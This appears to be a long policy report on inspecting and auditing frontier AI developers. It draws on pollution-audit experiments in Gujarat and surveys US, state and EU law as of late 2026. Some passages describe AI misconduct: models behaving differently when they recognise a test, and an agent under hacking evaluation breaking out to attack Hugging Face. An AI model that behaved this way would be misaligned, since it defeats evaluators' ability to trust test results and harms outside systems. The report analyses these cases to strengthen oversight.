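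Under the old system, 29 per cent of the reported readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and a suspicious number were just below it. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants on the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors.

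The plants also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. Truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had lacked such powers.

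The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other parts, and Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that it helped independently.

The paper gives a good argument that random assignment, back-checks and adequate fees depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, back-checks are a weak deterrent because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. And random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, while doing the job properly cost an estimated 26,000 more.

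The experiment never tested the central pool on its own, so a government that copies only the pool would be relying on an untested measure. The pool was also unusual because it held money raised for the study. Plants forced to pay into one might have challenged it in court, as Gujarat's industry had already challenged the original audit rule, unsuccessfully.

### More inspections, or better-chosen ones

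Alongside the audit study, the same researchers ran an experiment with the government's own inspectors, reported in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of 960 plants, 481 got extra inspections, according to J-PAL's summary. Each could expect about three a year, with one in the first quarter and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. A lottery decided which plants got the extra visits, so the regulator could not choose them.

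In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator found no more of the extreme polluters, those emitting five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly.

The inspections assigned by lottery were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found many moderate breaches that the regulator would not have punished severely. Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator's behaviour and estimated that the inspections it chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental results.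 They also concluded that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted and could have cut emissions further with better monitoring.

This does not contradict the American studies, where random inspections did reduce injuries. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

An AI inspectorate would oversee so few developers that it could visit them all. Inspectors would mostly need to decide which models, tests and records to examine at each one. The Gujarat results suggest letting them choose most of these. A few should still be selected at random, because inspectors who look only where they expect problems can't learn what they miss elsewhere.

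### AI evaluators and their clients

The outside evaluators who test frontier models today work under contract to the companies whose models they judge, an arrangement close to Gujarat's old system. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand and she has a bill to defend, but the incentive she describes is the one that produced false readings in Gujarat.

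In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also wanted companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. If several groups test the same model, each can check the others' results.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Like Rosenbacke and colleagues, she favours a common pool funded by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would stop a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report. But if the developer still decides which evaluators get access, they still have a reason to avoid displeasing it. Assigning evaluators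 at random would solve that problem, but it requires enough competent evaluators to choose from, and the work takes expertise in fields ranging from cybersecurity to mental health.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that companies that commission an assessment only because the law requires one tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. No payment scheme will fix this problem. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strict legal requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, since a law can force a reluctant company to test properly and also make a conscientious one more defensive.

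A trustworthy audit requires access as well as independence, because an honest auditor who sees very little can still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors get more access at each higher level.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. An auditor at Larkfield might test the finished model and read the trial results the company hands over. At level 2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines risks across the whole company. The Larkfield auditor might read the safety team's records and interview the people who approved the release.

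At level 3 the auditor assumes still less, and at level 4 she can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. For Larkfield, that might mean proving that customers use the model she tested and that the company is not training another one elsewhere. Auditors at the upper levels could examine the model's internals, the training process and how computing power is allocated, with a few auditors reading the most sensitive material on site.

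Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit cannot rule out that the company deceived the auditor. An audit can also go out of date within days because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

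They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. It would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks if it repeated some of the tests itself. A body that only reviewed paperwork might have passed many of Gujarat's false reports, because their numbers looked fine.

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. The closest study, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is a computer simulation in which six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, funders, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs the developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others language models play those parts.

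Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to cheat on, but the test can still measure the wrong thing. In the main study, secrecy brought test scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests but moved them further from it on the other three. On a medical test, for example, the secret version gave more credit for general reasoning and less for knowledge, and the developers were stronger at reasoning.

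A much smaller comparison involves an evaluator that earns fees from developers. A developer can pay to submit several versions of its model each round, with only the best score counting, and can also pay for early information about new tests. Multiple attempts inflate scores even if the evaluator is honest. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten attempts by equally good models will be about 3 points too high on average. Developers make multiple attempts in practice too. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

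When language models played the parts, the paid evaluator's scores drifted slightly further from customers' satisfaction, and developers put slightly less of their budgets into safety, but these findings come from only two pairs of runs. The effect on market concentration went in opposite directions in the two kinds of simulation, and neither result was firm. Dave and colleagues chose the size of the early-access advantage so that its effect would be visible, and they say their simulation does not predict any real market. The simulation shows that an evaluator's business model can distort results without anyone falsifying a report, and random back-checks of individual readings would not catch that distortion.

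### Measuring safety when nothing has happened

All the field studies relied on countable events or emissions. Even with 13,251 workplaces, the federal lottery's result was borderline on the stricter analysis. An AI inspectorate would watch a handful of companies for harms that are rare and may have no precedent.

Suppose the industry has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and inspection halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent without inspection and 95 per cent with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether inspection had helped, even though halving the risk would be a very large benefit.

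AI models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test. Plants in Gujarat could do something similar, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Somebody at the plant would have to decide to do that, whereas a model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. Its good results would then mislead the developer as well as the inspector.

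An inspectorate could still measure several things that come before a disaster. The one borrowed most directly from Gujarat is the rate of false clearance. Inspectors would take a random fifth of the tests in which developers reported no dangerous ability, have an independent team repeat them, and publish how often the new result contradicted the old one. However, if both teams use the same weak method, their results will agree even though both are wrong.

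An AI inspectorate could test evaluators by giving them a model with a dangerous behaviour hidden in it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The inspectorate could repeat the test often enough to calculate a detection rate, which it can never do with real catastrophes.

Inspectors could check whether a model behaves differently under test by slipping test requests into its ordinary traffic and comparing its answers with those from the formal evaluation. A large gap would itself be a finding, whatever the formal scores were.

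Incident counts need more care, for the reason Levine gave about injury logs. If inspectors make Larkfield keep a better log, it will record more incidents, and a minister who judges the inspectorate by that number will conclude it has failed. Reports from outside the company are more reliable. When AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026, for example, the owners of those sites could have reported the attacks whatever the developers wrote in their logs. Insurers and cloud providers could supply similar figures.

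The inspectorate could also choose at random which of a developer's tests to examine more closely. Researchers could then compare hundreds of tests even though there are only a few companies. Levine urged Congress to build this kind of evaluation into government programmes from the start, and complained that after forty years there was still little rigorous evidence on workplace inspection.

None of these numbers measures safety. Gujarat's extra inspections more than doubled the share of plants with citations but barely changed compliance, so an AI inspectorate could report more findings every year while the danger stayed the same. The share of planted problems that inspectors find is harder to inflate, as long as the staff who plant them don't report to the inspectors, but it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

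## The United States: company pledges, state laws and federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no AI safety law, so no federal safety inspector had the right to enter a frontier developer's premises and ask for its test results. The federal government had instead asked for early access to new models, kept some of them off the market, and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. Three states had passed AI safety laws, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would turn many of the companies' promises into legal duties.

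### Pledges and early access

President Biden brokered the first federal safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, such agreements have been a common federal approach ever since, although the models have become far more powerful. Congress mostly discussed AI policy. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and safeguards for it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, described the results in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV: "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

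CAISI, the office that tests AI models for the government, also dates from the Biden years, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports, so a president could probably shrink or reorganise it without anyone's approval.

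The second Trump administration dismantled much of Biden's AI safety policy in its first year. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it put some federal funding at risk for states with such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

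Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. By early May the White House was considering a working group of officials and executives to plan how the government could see new models before their public release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a group designed with the help of the companies under review could not be independent.

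Trump signed the order on 2 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Larkfield, the invented developer, could choose whether to let officials try its new model before release. If the officials disliked what they found in the biology trial, a voluntary review would not require Larkfield to delay the release for a second trial.

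### Models held back without a safety law

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could stop a model anyway. Export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June until 1 July. CNA reports that Washington "forced" the company to suspend its most advanced models.

Export controls are the only publicly known formal legal basis for any of these restrictions. They are an odd basis for them, because they contain no test of whether a model is safe for the public. But a model that a company offers over the internet reaches foreign customers as easily as American ones, which may explain how an export rule could interrupt the whole service.

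The administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Such a request needs no legal basis if the company agrees to it, but it is hard to refuse a government that can make a competitor's models unavailable for 19 days.

These were apparently not isolated cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for federal rules, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI has an interest in making the present arrangement look lawless, but the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to license AI models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Neither account identifies a legal power beyond the export rules, or a standard that a company could read in advance and try to meet.

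American officials in 2026 could stop a model but had to ask permission to test it. Britain's Victorian railway inspectors, by contrast, could investigate freely but could not make a company fit better brakes. The American arrangement is bad for safety, because an official who sees only what a company chooses to show may block the wrong model. It is also bad for the company, which gets no hearing and no reasons. This helps explain why Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval for any halt.

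### The incidents of the summer

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company said the agent had been taking part in an internal test of its hacking ability, which "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The breach was one of a series of attacks on business and government websites by agents under test that year. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, complained that people were treating the breach as "a giant oopsie we can learn from".

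House members introduced two bills two days later. The breach clearly influenced the first, the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. The Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

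The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It defines an incident as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The drafters may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every successful test attack, which is sensible, but companies should have to report an agent that leaves the test and attacks someone else's computers. The bill was written in two days, which may explain the gap.

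The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a longer history. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had motivated her. On 4 June they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to write risk plans and report serious incidents, given CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

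The draft's writers split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Science Committee approved eleven bills carrying most of the package in July, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

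The breach gave an existing text more urgency, much as the Armagh disaster did for the railway inspectors' old recommendations. But Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory 79 days after Armagh, while Congress had still passed nothing by 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is a little unfair, because Armagh killed eighty people and the Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and Congress spent much of the autumn away campaigning. Congress also had no equivalent of an automatic brake to mandate, since nobody has a tested device that keeps an AI agent inside its test.

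### Embedded evaluators and the Accord

The companies responded faster. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because he feared that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. In it he also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

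An embedded evaluator could have been useful in July, because she would have seen tests of unreleased models as they happened. An auditor who arrives shortly before a release would have missed the test that led to the breach. But the company can ask the evaluator to leave, and it decides which meetings she attends. The pledge therefore gives her more access than an ordinary auditor has, but not the legal rights of an inspector.

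On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems they should not reach. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes them if they don't. The third is an independent outside auditor that assesses the whole arrangement. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, to which both the team and the auditor report.

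Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Its text leaves open whether to turn these steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring noted a legal risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards together, since competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would ease that problem, because the companies would be following a legal duty rather than an agreement with each other.

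On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and they have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, which means about the start of February 2027. Members of this body met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

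- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so an auditor could sign a contract without knowing the standards she will audit against. Companies can add the standards later, but a company would naturally tend to write standards it already meets. The statement does not specify what the auditor may see, who will read her report, or what happens if she finds something bad.

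Under the Accord, the company also chooses its auditor and apparently pays it. Gujarat's old system worked the same way and produced many false readings. The Accord has none of the safeguards that worked in Gujarat, although AI companies have more to lose from a scandal than a textile mill does, and their first reports will get worldwide attention if they are published.

### What three states require

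California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government, but their laws mostly take the same approach. John Bailey's AEI paper *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies then check their claims.

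For now SB 53 is a disclosure law, and its arrangements for checking are less developed. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials will sort through incident reports. The Carnegie report says the state also needs more people who can evaluate models. Some of these people keep moving to the companies, including one of the report's writers, who has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, who has joined OpenAI.

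New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly a disclosure law. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit of developers from 2028, and is the only one of the three states' frontier laws to require regular examination by someone outside the company.

California's two 2026 laws on AI audits regulate the auditors. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. As Jefferson Public Radio describes them, the laws govern who may check a developer's work and how, but don't give the state its own inspectors. The registry would still help California enforce an audit requirement if it later adopted one, and Illinois developers will need competent auditors well before then.

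Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. No recommendation appeared to have been published by early December. If the group recommends requiring embedded evaluators, the legislature would still need to decide whether they can demand records, and whether they work for the state or for a firm the developer pays.

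None of the five state laws provides for inspection by officials with a right of entry. The fines are also small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps on total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. The highest cap would be 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The federal draft of June would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored one duty for three months could have owed about $90 million.

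Disclosure in one state has effects elsewhere, because people in Texas can also read a safety framework that Larkfield publishes for California. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against fixed technical standards but a weaker one against inspection, because an inspector's right to see a company's records does not go out of date when the models change.

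### Three federal bills

State laws have shaped the argument in Washington. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

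Two competing proposals followed within weeks. On 2 December the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block a dangerous model. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, supplemented on state law by Trahan's summary.

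| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | No licence | Licence required | No licence, but models must meet federal safety standards |
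| Who can halt a model | The federal government | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary |
| When it starts | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |
| State law | Stronger laws stand, weaker ones give way | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand |

The three bills would treat Larkfield's ambiguous biology trial differently. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would review Larkfield's work, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so Larkfield's own threshold would still matter a lot unless the danger looked serious enough for the government to block the model. Under the MONITOR Act, Larkfield could not release the model until the regulator approved it, and a trial too small to settle the question would be a good reason to refuse. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator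 already working at Larkfield could test the model herself before Larkfield's own researchers started using it, since the bill covers internal use as well as public release.

Only the SAFE AI Act would create inspection rather than audit, because it would put government staff inside the companies to do the testing. The other two rely on private organisations backed by a public regulator. Whether that is good enough depends on details such as who assigns the organisations to developers and who repeats a sample of their tests.

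ARI has the most developed answer to these questions. It separates *compliance*, whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from *adequacy*, whether that framework is good enough. It would never let a private firm judge adequacy. Government examiners would also do all the compliance work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market in verification firms yet. If enough firms became competent, then for each kind of risk the developer would choose one examiner and the government would eventually assign a second. The government would permanently do a share of the examinations, partly so that its staff could reproduce a private firm's work. This is close to Gujarat's combination of random assignment and back-checks, though ARI's version is slightly weaker because the developer picks one of its two examiners.

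Under ARI's emergency rule, an order to halt a model would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

The SAFE AI Act covers issues that the other bills barely address. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when unintended model behavior harms outsiders, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

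Measuring how fast capability grows would be much harder than checking whether a company ran a test. Researchers have no agreed unit of capability, and a developer could argue that its new model is only a modest improvement on the tests that matter. Limits on inputs such as computing power, which the draft also allows, would be easier to enforce. But like the computation thresholds in older bills, they have a weakness, because a company can find ways to build more capable models with the same hardware.

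The draft's other weakness is its timetable. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its duties would take effect in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would have to write standards and hire people who could earn far more at the companies. But the incoming president would inherit an inspectorate that had barely started work, and could easily leave it understaffed.

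### The argument over self-policing

Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. He sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and he dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". He wants the companies to police themselves. The Accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns the public's trust.

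There is a better case for this than the president usually makes. The Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while the most demanding of the three bills may never pass and would take 18 months to come fully into force if it did. Most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway is right to complain about this concentration of expertise, but it means that a government inspectorate created tomorrow would have to learn a good deal from the firms it inspected. If the auditors do honest work, a later legislature could copy whatever proves useful.

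Schiff points to competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he told a conference in October there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem". This is the free-riding problem from the economics of voluntary schemes. The Accord eases it slightly because several of the largest developers signed, but other developers have promised nothing under it, and signatories can quietly do the minimum.

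In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs makes the simpler objection that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy's argument might persuade more Republicans. She thinks companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that clear rules and an outside check would let them show this.

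Schiff has the stronger argument, partly because the administration has not followed its own argument that companies can be trusted to police themselves. In June it shut off two of Anthropic's models, evidently because it had concluded that some decisions were too important to leave to a developer. It is hard to see why the government should make such decisions under export rules when a statute could set out the criteria and give the company a hearing.

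### The Congress of 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will have enough seats to pass a bill in the House without Republican support, but a Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so they would need four Republican votes there.

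The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues count it as the only bipartisan bill of the three. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. When Trahan dropped the override of stronger state laws, Obernolte did not formally sign on to the new version, but the two are still talking.

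Some Republicans and much of the industry want one national rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who is preparing a frontier safety bill, opposed even a temporary override of state law. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The disagreement therefore does not follow party lines neatly, and a narrow override in exchange for real inspection powers is at least imaginable. According to AP, though, lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal law should override state law at all.

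They have not agreed on who should write the bill either. Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December, backed a joint one. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said taking the issue away from committees like his "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act passed before the outgoing Congress ends, without waiting for agreement on a committee.

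Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covered children's safety, electricity prices and copyright, but he doubted they could do so and still satisfy their voters.

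If a bill passes, it will more likely resemble the FRONTIER Act than the SAFE AI Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. Nobody has claimed as much support for putting government evaluators inside the companies. In the states, too, modest bills have become law while the most demanding have failed, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

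The states may act before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Purser thinks existing state laws are one reason Congress is under more pressure than it was a year ago. Each new state law that differs from California's also gives developers, including those that would have been content with the Accord, another reason to want a federal statute.

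## The European Union, Britain and South Korea: three routes to inspection powers

The European Union already has many of the powers that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test general-purpose AI models, demand records from their developers, order changes and impose fines. Britain has expert testers, but they need a developer's permission to test its models. South Korea lets officials enter an AI company's offices, but the largest fine is about $20,000.

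### The European code

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out the Act's requirements for model developers. All of them must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with what the Act calls *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses these risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

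These duties are very general, so the EU published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 with methods for meeting them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework, report each model's risks to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and report serious incidents by set deadlines. A separate EU code, with over 180 signatories, covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

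Signing the code is optional, but developers must meet the duties in the Act either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, much as a British firm does when it departs from an approved safety code. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to sign or to comply with the three chapters in some other way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 but still had the same legal duties as its rivals.

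Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting the amount. The drawback is that the regulator then has the company's promises in writing. If Larkfield, the invented developer, signs the code, officials can compare its promise about biological risk with the small trial it actually ran.

Much of the safety chapter would have looked familiar to developers that had promised in Seoul in 2024 to write safety frameworks. The EU backed a voluntary practice with a legal duty, and it passed the Act before AI had caused anything like the Armagh disaster.

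### Documents, access, orders and fines

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the four articles of the Act that contain the Commission's main powers. If the AI Office were worried about Larkfield's biology trial, it could use Article 91 to ask for the raw scores, the trial's design and anything else it needed to judge whether Larkfield had met its duties. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, according to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

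If the documents don't settle the question, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Larkfield would have to give them access, which can extend beyond the version customers use. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts.

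Under Article 93, the Commission can order Larkfield to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It would normally hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Larkfield could then offer to run the larger trial its safety team wanted, and the Commission could make that offer binding. This is close to the negotiated agreements that Segerson and Miceli modelled, except that the regulator doesn't need a new law to carry out its threat and the company can't quietly drop its promise later.

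Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, hundreds of times the highest cap in the American state laws. The fines also apply to misleading answers and to refusing access to a model, so hiding a bad result could cost Larkfield as much as the breach. The Commission uses such powers under its other digital laws. In July it fined Google €890 million for breaking competition rules for large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

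The Commission has weaker powers to enter a developer's premises. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI *systems*, meaning products built on models. These include systems made by the same company as the underlying model, so a developer's own chatbot might well qualify, which would let officials enter the premises. For the model itself, they have to work from documents and technical access. They could get the scores from Larkfield's trial, but they have no clear right to a private interview with the biologist who ran it.

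Whistleblowers and complainants can fill some of that gap. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain about that model's developer. Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

### The first requests

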